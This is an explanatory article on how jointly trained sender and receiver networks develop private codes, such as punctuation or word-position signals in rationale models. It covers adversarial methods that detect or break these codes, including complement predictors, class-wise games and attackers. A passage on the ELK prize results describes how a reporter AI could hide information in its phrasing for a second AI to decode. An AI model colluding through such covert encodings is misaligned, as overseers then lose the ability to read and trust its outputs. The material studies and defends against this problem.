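# Using an adversary to stop jointly trained models from colluding

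## Why jointly trained models invent private codes

Some machine-learning systems consist of two neural networks that learn together. The sender takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and produces a message about it. The receiver uses the message to answer a question about the input, such as what the photograph shows or whether the reviewer liked the film. In the simplest version the receiver sees only the message, while in others it also sees some or all of the input. Training adjusts both networks solely to raise the receiver's accuracy. Research papers use various names for the two roles, including generator and predictor, or prover and verifier.

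The setup goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 used a signalling game to study how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. In Lewis's game, any pairing of signals with situations works as long as both players keep to it. This is a problem for people who build jointly trained models, because they usually want others to understand the messages too, and the receiver's accuracy does not measure that.

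### Six equally good codes

A short piece of algebra shows why. Write s for the sender's rule, which turns an input x into a message s(x), and r for the receiver's rule, which turns a message into an answer. Training minimizes the average loss

L(s, r) = E[ℓ(r(s(x)), y)],

where y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. Now take any permutation π of the messages, meaning any rule that swaps them around one for one. Let the sender apply π to everything it sends, and let the receiver apply the inverse, π⁻¹, before it reads. On every input the new pair gives r(π⁻¹(π(s(x)))) = r(s(x)). Every answer is the same as before, and so the loss is exactly the same.

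Suppose the inputs are pictures of cats, dogs and birds in equal numbers, and the sender may send A, B or C. There are 27 ways to assign a symbol to each animal. Six of them give every animal its own symbol (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, in the order cat, dog, bird), and each scores 100% with a receiver that has learned the matching key. Another 18 use only two symbols, so two animals share a symbol and accuracy is at most two thirds. The last three use the same symbol for every animal, so the receiver can only guess. Training on accuracy therefore pushes the sender and receiver towards one of the six good codes, and which one they reach depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

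If the symbols are the English words "cat", "dog" and "bird", there are still six codes, and one of them is English. In another, the sender uses "bird" for every cat, and the pair scores just as well. With ten meanings and ten words, there are 3,628,800 codes, and only one of them is English.

An outsider gets little from such a code. Suppose two pairs are trained separately, chance alone picks each pair's code, and the second pair's receiver is given the first pair's messages. It will get all three animals right one time in six, exactly one right three times in six, and none right two times in six. On average, it gets one animal in three right, the same as guessing.

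A code like this is a private convention. It works only because the sender and receiver trained together, and a message in it is not in itself evidence for what it signals. Collusion means that a pair scores well through a private convention, and does not imply that the networks intend to collude. A grounded message, by contrast, is evidence for the answer no matter who sends it.

The algebra assumes that the messages are interchangeable, so anything that makes one message easier to send or more likely than another can break the tie between codes. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), messages take energy to send and some meanings come up more often than others, which gives agents with no shared training some basis for settling on the same code. Pretraining on human text also breaks the tie, since a language model starts out using "cat" for cats. But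 a loss that counts only the receiver's answers doesn't penalize the models for drifting away from English later.

### What trained pairs send

The field of emergent communication studies the codes that networks develop in games like these. In an early and much-copied experiment, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) showed a sender and a receiver the same two photographs, drawn from images of 463 everyday concepts. Only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver chose a photograph, and both earned a payoff of 1 if the choice was right. After 50,000 training games, every version succeeded in at least 99% of test games.

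The meaning of the symbols was less clear. One type of sender used two of its 100 available symbols, while another type used as many as 58. Objects that shared a symbol belonged to the same broad category, such as mammals or weapons, more often than expected by chance, and the two-symbol code seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things. Lazaridou and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that the symbols had come to represent ordinary concepts.

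Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) cast doubt on that reading in *How agents see things*. They reran the game from 100 random starting points and then tested the trained networks on random noise. Networks that had trained only on photographs still picked the right input 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version of the game, where sender and receiver had trained on different pictures of the same two concepts, they did so 87% of the time. A symbol that meant "dog" would be no use on random noise, so the symbols must have stood for something else.

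The networks' internal representations supported the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how closely two networks matched in which pictures they represented as similar. In the original game, the sender and receiver matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the image features they had started from. The sender represented two photographs of avocados very differently, although the original features placed them close together, and it represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The earlier category scores were therefore a weak test, because a code can match human categories somewhat better than chance and still rest on low-level properties that no person would recognize.

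Such codes also tend to carry little more information than the task requires. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, gave a sender an eight-bit number and a receiver some of its bits. The pairs that learned the task settled on messages carrying little more than the bits the receiver lacked. In a second game, the receiver had to classify images of two handwritten digits, and the messages again carried close to the minimum needed to name the class. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that the sender does the classifying itself and passes on the label instead of a description of the image. This is efficient, but the message can't serve as an explanation because it contains only the label, with no supporting detail to check.

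Tests with new partners support the claim that the codes are private. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), agents found it substantially harder to communicate with unfamiliar partners than with the ones they had trained with. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) turned the permutation argument into a training method. It randomly shuffled the symbols passed between the two agents, with a new shuffle for each episode, so the agents could not rely on a fixed assignment of symbols. This improved their performance with unfamiliar partners.

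Another fix is to tie the symbols to human labels. Lazaridou and colleagues had their sender alternate between the game and an ordinary labelling task, in which it learned the conventional names of photographed objects. They then put people in the receiver's place and showed them two pictures and the sender's word. People chose the right picture 68% of the time, even though few of the pictures contained an object the sender had learned to name. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly. The labelling task did ground the symbols, though far from perfectly. But somebody has to supply the labels, and they are much harder to find for the reasons behind a classification or the steps of a difficult proof than for photographs.

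### When people have to read the messages

Two networks can use "bird" for cats in a toy game without doing harm, but a private code is a problem when a person has to rely on the messages. A doctor may want to see which parts of a scan led to a diagnosis, or an engineer may want to follow a model's solution before using it. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to replace them with a second model during training. If the two models then develop a private code, their score rises, but the person gets something that only looks like an explanation or a proof. In text classifiers, the code can be as simple as a choice between punctuation marks.

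A similar worry has come up in research on AI honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show. An extra part of the network, the "reporter", answers people's questions about what the AI knows. One possible reporter translates the AI's knowledge faithfully, while another works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. The two give identical answers and get identical loss on questions that people can judge correctly for themselves, so, as with the six codes, the training score doesn't determine which one the network learns.

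Several researchers later proposed to break this tie by rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for solving the problem, objects that this invites a private code. The reporter could encode information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers where people are unsure of the truth, and the second AI could learn to decode it. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still encode information in claims about facts that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. These arguments are theoretical, and the last one assumes that such a code would be easy to compute. But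 they show that requiring plain English offers little protection when the reward depends only on how another model reads the answers.

### Terms for honest and dishonest messages

Game theory helps explain why a pair keeps using a private code once it has found one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Say a pair uses "bird" for cats, "cat" for dogs and "dog" for birds. If the sender alone switches to English, the receiver still applies the old key and gets every animal wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero. All six codes are equilibria, and so is the useless arrangement in which the sender always sends the same symbol and the receiver ignores it.

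Messages in these games are cheap talk, which means the sender can claim anything without direct penalty. A used-car owner's claim that the car runs beautifully is cheap talk. A verifiable message is one that the sender can choose or withhold but not fabricate. If nobody can forge the stamps in the car's service book, its pages are verifiable messages. The owner can leave out the page about the gearbox but cannot show a record of a repair that never happened. In machine learning, the usual verifiable message is a piece of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or a few words from a review. Verifiable messages can still form a private convention. If nearly every picture contains both sky and grass, a sender can pick a patch of sky to signal a cat and a patch of grass to signal a dog.

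In the theory of proofs in computer science, completeness is how reliably an honest sender can lead the receiver to the right answer, and soundness is how reliably the receiver avoids being led to a wrong answer by any sender. For example, a receiver might see a whole number and have to accept or decline the claim that it is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. The sender may send any number, and the receiver accepts only if the number sent is greater than 1, smaller than the original number, and divides it exactly. For 91, an honest sender can send 7. For 97, which is prime, no message works. Completeness and soundness are both perfect here, and the 7 is a grounded message because it proves that 91 is composite no matter who sends it.

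Suppose the pair has learned a different rule, in which 2 means "accept" and 3 means "decline". The shared training score is still 100%, because it measures only how the receiver does with its own sender, and there the receiver is still right every time. But the rule has no soundness, because anyone can get 97 accepted by sending a 2.

The order of play also matters. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the receiver commits to its rule first, knowing that senders will then respond as well as they can. An examination board does the same when it publishes a marking scheme, and if the scheme rewards length, students will write long essays. A receiver that commits first and expects some senders to profit from false claims does badly with the rule that 2 means "accept", because those senders will also send 2.

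### Adding an opponent

This suggests giving the pair an opponent with opposing interests, so that some codes no longer benefit them. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, notes that rewarding communication does not by itself produce anything like human language. It suggests that a partly competitive setting may be vital for resilient communication, for instance because agents then have to cope with lies.

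The opponent, or adversary, can be a third model or a second role that the sender plays. A competing adversary sends its own messages to the same receiver and tries to mislead it. In the number game, the adversary would send a 2 along with 97. A receiver that had learned the private rule would then lose points until it learned to check for divisors.

This works only if the message contains something the receiver can check. In the animal game, the receiver sees only a symbol, and the adversary can send any symbol. Once the adversary sends two of every three messages, it can make each symbol accompany each animal exactly a third of the time. The symbols then carry no information about the animal, so the receiver can only guess. The adversary has destroyed the private code, but the pair has no grounded code to replace it with.

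A watching adversary reads or judges the messages but cannot send any to the receiver. It may be an eavesdropper that tries to decode the pair's messages, or a model that examines the part of the input the sender left out and lowers the sender's reward if it finds evidence there. Because it never sends the receiver a false message, it does not test soundness directly. It can discourage a private convention only through the sender's reward.

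## An adversary that reads what the sender left out

One of the best-known watching adversaries comes from selective rationalization, a way of building text classifiers that show which words they relied on. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the method in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their sender reads a whole review and picks out a few words, called the rationale, and their receiver predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. Nobody tells the sender which words to pick. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for each selected word and another for each break in the selection, so the sender learns to pick short phrases that are enough to predict the rating well.

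The pair learned from beer reviews whose writers had given separate star ratings for look, smell and other aspects. For one beer with five stars for its look, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". About 96% of the words selected for look came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about look.

The sender gets the full input, so it can predict the rating itself and signal it through its choice of words. The words may therefore not explain the receiver's answer, even though they are verifiable messages and the only input the receiver gets.

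### Full stops and commas

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes two codes of this kind. In one, the sender picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. In the other, it picks the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The receiver can read the second code because it gets the review with the unselected words blanked out, which shows where the selected word stood. With either code, the receiver is right every time, but the rationale explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this form of collusion "degeneration".

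Such codes can start by accident. Early in training the sender picks words more or less at random, and a flexible receiver can find patterns in them that happen to fit the labels. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a receiver on a randomly selected 10% of each review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A receiver trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, so they held little real evidence. Once the receiver relies on an accidental pattern, the sender does best by supplying more of it, which strengthens the pattern. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of where this can end, in which the sender picked only a hyphen from a review that complained of stale cereal grains, and the receiver correctly answered "negative".

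Yu and colleagues found a less blatant case when they trained the 2016 model to judge the look of beers. It mostly selected colour words, such as "yellow", and reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole text. They suspect the pair had divided the colour words into positive and negative groups. The evidence is only suggestive, since colour does matter to how a beer looks.

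### Three conditions for a good rationale

Yu and colleagues set three conditions to rule out these codes. X stands for the review, Y for its label, R for the selected words and Rᶜ for the words left out. The entropy H(Y | R) measures how much uncertainty about the label remains after reading R. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it is 1 bit if R gives no information about the label and 0 if R determines it.

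- **Sufficiency:** the selected words predict the label as well as the whole review does, p(Y | R) = p(Y | X).
- **Comprehensiveness:** the leftover words predict it clearly worse, H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h, for some fixed margin h.
- **Compactness:** the sender selects at most s words, in a limited number of separate pieces.

The punctuation code is sufficient, because the receiver can read the label off the mark, and it is as compact as possible. But it isn't comprehensive, because the text the sender left out still contains all the words that express the reviewer's opinion. Anyone who reads that text can predict the label too.

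### The complement predictor

This suggests a way to catch the code during training. Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which reads only the leftover words and tries to predict the label from them. (They acknowledge that Carton and colleagues had independently proposed a similar system in 2018, for spotting personal attacks on social media.) The receiver and the complement predictor each minimize cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability:

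L_p = E[−log p̂(Y | R)] for the receiver,

L_c = E[−log p̂ᶜ(Y | Rᶜ)] for the complement predictor.

The sender minimizes

L_p + λ · max{L_p − L_c + h, 0} + penalties for length and breaks,

where λ sets the weight of the middle term. That term is zero if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the receiver's loss by at least h. Otherwise the sender pays for the shortfall. (The paper prints L_p and L_c with minus signs, but the margin term works as intended only if both are positive, as here.)

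Suppose that h is half a bit and that the wording of a review always determines its label. Under the punctuation code, both predictors are always right, so both losses are 0 and the margin term is 0.5. If the sender instead selects every word that reveals the reviewer's opinion, the receiver's loss is still 0, but the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss is 1 bit and the margin term is max{0 − 1 + 0.5, 0} = 0. When the sender and receiver train alone, the two strategies do equally well, but adding the adversary makes selecting the revealing words the better strategy.

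Each network trains to reduce its own loss. The sender's choices are all-or-nothing, so it can't learn by making small adjustments to a selection. Instead, it samples selections at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely, a method called policy gradient.

Yu and colleagues prove that a selection rule meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of the sender's loss, because it minimizes every term at once. If the receiver is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, L_p equals H(Y | R), which is never lower than H(Y | X) and equals it exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The margin term is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the last penalties are zero when it is compact.

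The theorem does not guarantee that such a rule exists. If the evidence in a review is spread over more than s words, a compact selection may have to leave out too much of it. The theorem also does not cover training, which can settle on a solution worse than the global optimum. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses this problem for a sender and receiver without an adversary. Once the receiver has adapted as well as it can, the loss is a concave function of the sender's selection probabilities, shaped like an upside-down bowl. Its low points are at the rim, where the sender always makes the same choice, and some are much worse than others.

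An experiment in the same paper shows how a pair can get stuck on the wrong text. The receiver first trained for 20 rounds on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes the beer's look. The pair then trained together to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). After this training, the pair selected the opening sentence in every test review, although that sentence contained the relevant passage in only 0.2% of them.

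### Results from 2019

The experiments in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used small recurrent networks, a kind of model that predates today's language models. They also tested the adversary against a label-aware sender, which is a harder case. A separate classifier reads the whole review and predicts its label, and the sender receives this prediction before selecting any words. The prediction helps the sender find relevant words, but it also makes collusion easier, because the sender only needs a way to signal the label to the receiver.

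The first of three main tasks was to judge a beer's look from a review covering all its aspects, with about 10% of the words selected. Precision here is the share of selected words that fall in passages that human annotators marked. The second task used only the sentences about look. The third was to name the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as cause and effect, from 19 options. The last two tasks had no human labels for the rationales, so Yu and colleagues measured how accurately a predictor could classify each example from the words the sender left out. For the pairs trained without an adversary, they trained this predictor separately so it had no influence on the sender.

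| Sender | Adversary | Full beer reviews: accuracy / precision (%) | Look only: accuracy / leftover accuracy (%) | Relations: accuracy / leftover accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 82.05 / 86.14 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 73.5 / 36.8 |
| Plain | Yes | 83.45 / 86.54 | 82.9 / 73.2 | 75.0 / 30.9 |
| Label-aware | No | 87.10 / 68.37 | 87.0 / 85.8 | 75.2 / 56.6 |
| Label-aware | Yes | 86.16 / 85.67 | 85.3 / 73.6 | 76.2 / 29.1 |

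The label-aware sender degenerated badly without the adversary. On full reviews, its accuracy of 87.10% almost matched the 87.59% of a classifier that read everything, but nearly a third of its selected words came from the wrong passages. Adding the adversary raised precision from 68.37% to 85.67% and lowered accuracy by about one point. In the look-only reviews without the adversary, the words the sender left out were almost as informative as the full text (85.8% accuracy against 87.1%), so the selection had removed hardly any evidence. The adversary reduced accuracy on the left-out words to 73.6% in these reviews, and from 56.6% to 29.1% on the relation task.

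The gains were much smaller for the plain sender. Precision barely changed, although recall, the share of marked words that the sender selected, rose from 79.98% to 85.16% when the sender could select 20% of the text. The adversary mostly made up for the harm caused by telling the sender the label. Precision is also a lenient measure because the annotators marked whole sentences, so even a comma from a marked sentence counts as a correct selection.

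Even with the adversary, the rationales were far from comprehensive. A predictor given only the leftover text scored 73.6% on the look-only reviews and 29.1% on the relations, well above the 51.3% and 4.9% that a predictor scores when the sender leaves nothing behind. Part of the reason may be the length limit, which held rationales to an average of eight words for beer and six for relations.

The adversary can also lead the sender to select irrelevant words along with the real evidence. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the label-aware sender trained with the adversary selected "loans" as well as the phrase about the company. "Loans" has nothing to do with the relation between "software" and "company", but Yu and colleagues suggest that it happened to correlate with the label in the data. The complement predictor can use any such correlation in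 the words left out, so training pushes the sender to select those words too.

The method worked less well in a further test, matching similar questions from the technical forum AskUbuntu. For the label-aware sender, the adversary raised the ranking score of the selected words from 45.08 to 48.55, but the leftover words scored almost as high, at 48.37. Yu and colleagues blame the many informative words in each question and a training procedure that often stopped before the sender had learned enough.

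They also ran a small human study in which two evaluators read look-only reviews with the selected words hidden by asterisks, guessed whether each review was positive, and said whether the remaining text had given them enough to go on. The evaluators said it had not in 43.5% of cases for the 2016 model and 54.0% for the label-aware model with the adversary. Their accuracy fell from 63.5% to 58.0%, where 50% would be chance. So people also found less evidence in the remaining text. But the two models differed in both the sender and the adversary, so the study can't separate the two effects. And because the evaluators never saw the selected words, it did not test whether a rationale helps a reader.

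### Four film reviews that defeat the adversary

The complement predictor penalizes the sender for leaving evidence behind. That does not quite amount to requiring that the selected words be evidence. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, show the gap with a counterexample built from four short film reviews, in which the sender uses the word "The" to signal a negation. The following set has the structure they describe:

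| Review | Label | Selected | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is very good | Positive | good | The film is very |
| The film is not good | Negative | The, good | film is not |
| The film is very bad | Negative | bad | The film is very |
| The film is not bad | Positive | The, bad | film is not |

The receiver classifies all four reviews correctly because each selection is different and always goes with the same label. Yet an outsider can't infer anything about a review's label from knowing that it contains the selected words. "Good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, as does the combination of "The" and "good", and the same is true of "bad". In technical terms, the presence of these words has zero mutual information with the label. The leftover words don't help either, since "The film is very" remains once from a positive review and once from a negative one, as does "film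 is not".

The trick works because the label depends on both the adjective ("good" or "bad") and whether the review contains "not", and neither helps predict the label without the other. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). The sender passes on the adjective openly and the negation in code. The original negation stays in the text the sender left out, where the complement predictor can read it but can't use it to predict the label without the adjective.

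L_p is 0 and L_c is 1 bit. An honest sender that selected "very good", "not good", "very bad" and "not bad" would get the same losses, so the adversary no longer gives the honest sender an advantage. As long as the limits on length and breaks permit the selections, the code is a global optimum under the 2019 theorem. Requiring a single unbroken phrase would not help, because the sender could select just "very" or "not" when the adjective is "good", and add the neighbouring "is" when it is "bad". The receiver could still classify every review, and the leftover words would still be useless to the adversary.

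The theorem allows this because its sufficiency condition treats the sender's habits as given. With this sender, "good" on its own means a positive review, since the sender would have added "The" if the review had said "not good". But among all reviews that contain "good", only half are positive. Liu and colleagues' *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* traces degeneration in general to the same mistake. Training estimates how well a selection predicts the label given the current sender, but researchers read the result as a fact about the words.

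Wäldchen and colleagues do not claim their example is very likely in practice. They think XOR-like patterns are especially likely in text, though images can contain them too. They also point out that the selected words overlap substantially with the informative ones, so a more careful objective might solve the problem. Their concern is mainly theoretical, because nobody can prove that this kind of adversary forces informative messages without first excluding such cases. A second obstacle to a proof, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, also affects their own design.

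A sender can get round the adversary more simply, without any special pattern in the data. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give a thought experiment in which a sender selects all the relevant evidence, then adds the first word of the review if it is positive or the first two words if it is negative. The leftovers contain nothing useful, so the complement predictor has no effect. The receiver can ignore the evidence and read only the added words. Zheng and colleagues note that the longer rationale makes the problem harder to spot because it looks reasonable. Unlike the film reviews, this example shows that even when the message includes good evidence, nothing in the losses requires the receiver to use it.

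### How later work judges the method

Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* retested the three-player method on beer reviews, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall against human labels. The method scored 68.2, 66.7 and 50.3 for look, aroma and palate, compared with 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for a plain sender and receiver. On film reviews, the adversary raised the score from 24.1 to 28.0. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reprints results for nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length. The three-player method did better than the plain pair in six and worse in three, in one case scoring 14.0 against 29.3. Both papers propose other methods that scored higher in almost every comparison.

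In *FR*, Liu and colleagues credit the complement predictor and similar additions with greatly reducing degeneration, but argue that they only partly correct a receiver that has already learned from bad selections. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) call the three-player game sensible and widely used, but say it only partly prevents the sender from encoding the answer.

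Degeneration remains a problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that it is more severe when the sender and receiver start as pretrained language models. In the experiments for *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), degeneration appeared in most cases, usually as a code based on position, often involving the first sentence.

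Several newer methods change how the receiver learns, because a code only works if the receiver learns to read it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains the receiver on arbitrary subsets of the input instead of the sender's selections. In the film example, such a receiver would learn that reviews containing "The" and "good" are positive half the time, and the code would fail. Brinner and Zarrieß use a single model that learns to classify from the full text and also marks the important words. They still penalise the model for leaving evidence in the unmarked words, but it never learns to classify from its own selections. The drawback is that the unmarked words can influence the answer, which the 2016 design ruled out. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu and colleagues) keeps the original sender and receiver and adds an attacker, which selects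 words from the same review to push the receiver towards the wrong label.

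## An adversary that tries to mislead the same receiver

If a receiver has learned that a full stop means "positive", a competing adversary can mislead it by selecting a full stop from a negative review. It can rarely do the same with "a gorgeous ruby colour", because few negative reviews contain such a phrase. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bases a training method on this difference. The same four researchers also proposed the complement predictor that year, but here the adversary sends its own selections to the receiver instead of reading the text that wasn't selected.

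### A case for each label

Chang and colleagues wanted a model that gives evidence for every possible label, like a list of pros and cons. For the label "negative", a factual generator trains only on negative reviews, and a counterfactual generator trains only on positive ones. Both try to select words that look like evidence of a negative review. A discriminator reads each selection and estimates the probability that it came from the factual generator, which amounts to estimating whether the review is negative. The discriminator is the receiver, and the counterfactual generator is the competing adversary. Another three players do the same for "positive".

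Write F for a factual selection, C for a counterfactual one, and d for the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator minimizes

L_d = −P(neg) · E[log d(F) | neg] − P(pos) · E[log(1 − d(C)) | pos].

The factual generator maximizes the average d(F), and the counterfactual generator maximizes the average d(C). Both have to keep their selections short and mostly unbroken. After training, the true label of a new review is unknown, so the factual generators for both labels run on it. From one review of a beer's appearance, they selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for "positive" and "really light body like water" as evidence for "negative".

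With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the best possible discriminator answers

d(Z) = f(Z) / (f(Z) + c(Z)),

where f(Z) and c(Z) are the rates at which the two generators send the message Z. Suppose the factual generator sends a comma from every negative review. Nearly all positive reviews contain commas too, so the counterfactual generator can copy the code and the discriminator's estimate falls to 50%. Now suppose that "awful" occurs in 40% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. Even if the counterfactual generator sends it at every opportunity, the estimate for "awful" is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. The factual generator therefore does better with "awful" than with commas.

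### What the proof assumes

Chang and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. The counterfactual generator's best strategy is to send each word as often as the factual generator does, or as often as the word occurs in its own reviews, whichever is less. Given this strategy, the factual generator does best by choosing words that are more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. If the length limit leaves no room for all of these words, it keeps the set that is most informative about the negative class. Without a tight limit, it can also add commas, which neither help nor hurt.

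The theorem treats a review as an unordered collection of words. It assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class and that the generators select each word independently. It covers only two classes, and Chang and colleagues leave a guarantee for more classes to future work. It also assumes that the discriminator and the counterfactual generator always respond optimally to the factual generator. In practice, all the networks learn together and could get stuck. For example, if the discriminator answers 50% to every message, neither generator can improve its score by changing. The proof therefore does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the method "will not suffer from degeneration".

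Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, since the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. The assumption excludes the four film reviews that defeated the complement predictor, where every word is equally common in both classes. But an adversary can still copy the sender's code in those reviews. The sender signalled "positive" by picking only "good" from "The film is very good", and the adversary can pick only "good" from "The film is not good". It couldn't copy "very good", because neither negative review contains that phrase. So a competing adversary can expose a code that a watching adversary missed, even in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

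### Results for class-wise rationales

Chang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon, beer and hotel reviews, again with small recurrent networks. They compared it with the plain sender and receiver from 2016 and with a method that explains an already trained classifier. Class-wise training matched human annotations best in five of the six beer and hotel tasks. Its F1 score was 59.9 for a beer's look, compared with 56.2 for the plain pair, and 50.9 for palate, compared with 47.5.

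Chang and colleagues' method did much worse on aroma, with 40.1 against 57.3. They suggest that the annotated passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their method selects only the praise or only the criticism. It then sometimes adds words about other aspects of the beer to reach the required length.

Tests with people gave similar results. Crowdworkers saw only the selected words and guessed both the aspect and the rating, which random guessing would get right one time in six. For palate, they got both right 68% of the time with class-wise rationales and 50% with the plain pair's rationales. For aroma, they did worse with class-wise rationales, at 42% compared with 57%.

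These results give little direct evidence about private codes, because Chang and colleagues did not measure how often the plain pair used one. Their method also differs from the plain pair in looking for evidence on both sides. They chose each method's settings by its score on the annotated test reviews, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

### How a sender creates a correlation

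Liu and colleagues' *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* keeps the ordinary sender and receiver and uses an adversary to find any code the two have developed. The paper first explains how such a code can arise from clean data. Let Z be the selected words, Y the label and g the sender (the "generator" in the paper). People who read a rationale want to know P(Y | Z), or how well those words predict the label in general. But the receiver sees only the examples the sender has chosen, so it learns P(Y | Z, g).

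Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every one contains a full stop and a comma. A full stop gives no information about the label, so P(positive | full stop) = 0.5. Early in training, the sender happens to pick the full stop from 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, and the comma from the rest. Among the full stops the receiver sees, P(positive | full stop, g) = 0.8. Once the receiver has learned this, the sender earns more reward by also sending full stops from the other 20 positive reviews. In the end the probability reaches 1, although the reviews have not changed.

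The sender creates this correlation while selecting, so cleaning the data can't remove it. The spurious correlations that researchers usually try to remove are already in the data, such as good-looking beers also tending to taste good.

Liu and colleagues' first evidence is the earlier test in which a receiver reached about 95% accuracy on randomly selected words. That figure is for the training reviews, and the receiver did much worse on new ones. This is expected, because a sender that picks words at random can't create a lasting link between words and labels. The test therefore shows only the first step towards a code.

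Jethani and colleagues give a clearer example of a finished code. They tested L2X, an earlier method in which a sender selects parts of an image for a receiver to classify. When the sender could select only one pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit, the receiver still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They then gave the same pixels to a separate evaluator that had trained on random sets of pixels instead of the sender's selections. It was correct 11.4% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

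### Attack and instruction

Liu and colleagues' attacker is a third network that reads the same review as the sender and selects its own words. In a task with two labels, coded as 0 and 1, it minimizes

L_attack = H(1 − Y, r(a(X))),

where X is the review, a(X) is the attacker's selection, r is the receiver, and H is the cross-entropy between the target label and the receiver's answer. The target here is the wrong label. With more than two classes, the method picks a wrong label at random for each attack. If the receiver reads full stops as positive and commas as negative, the attacker can send a full stop from every negative review and a comma from every positive one.

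The sender and receiver still minimize their usual loss, H(Y, r(s(X))), where s(X) is the sender's selection. The receiver has a second loss as well:

L_instruct = H([½, ½], r(a(X))).

The "instruction" trains the receiver to give both labels equal probability when it sees the attacker's words. It changes only the receiver. Training alternates between updating the cooperating pair and updating the attacker. The attacker has a length limit like the sender's, but the words it selects don't have to form an unbroken phrase, because meaningless patterns are often scattered through a text.

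At first sight, the instruction might also teach the receiver to ignore real evidence. A negative review may contain some praise, and the attacker can select it. What protects real evidence is that praise is more common in positive reviews. Let p be the share of positive reviews from which the sender sends a given word, and q the share of negative reviews from which the attacker sends it. The receiver gets a target of 1 for the sender's messages and ½ for the attacker's. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its best answer is the weighted average

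(p + q/2) / (p + q).

Liu and colleagues give an equivalent formula and note that the answer is at least 0.75 whenever p is at least q. The receiver will therefore still classify real praise as positive.

The same formula shows a weakness. In the 200-review example, suppose "lovely" occurs in every positive review and in 20 of the negative ones. The sender can signal "positive" with either "lovely" or a full stop, and the attacker copies that signal whenever it can. The table shows how confident the receiver becomes that the message means "positive". The last column applies the discriminator formula from Chang and colleagues' game to the same numbers.

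| Message | Positive reviews containing it | Negative reviews containing it | No adversary | Attack and instruction | Class-wise game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 100 | 100 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| "lovely" | 100 | 20 | 100% | 92% | 83% |

Without an adversary, the code and the evidence do equally well. With the instruction, the evidence does better, since the sender's loss on a positive review is now 0.13 bits with "lovely" and 0.42 bits with a full stop. The code still partly works, because the receiver still rates "positive" as more likely than not after a full stop. In Chang and colleagues' class-wise game, the discriminator learns to treat the adversary's messages as false, whereas Liu and colleagues' receiver learns to treat them as neutral. The class-wise game therefore removes all of the code's value, but it also lowers confidence in real evidence further.

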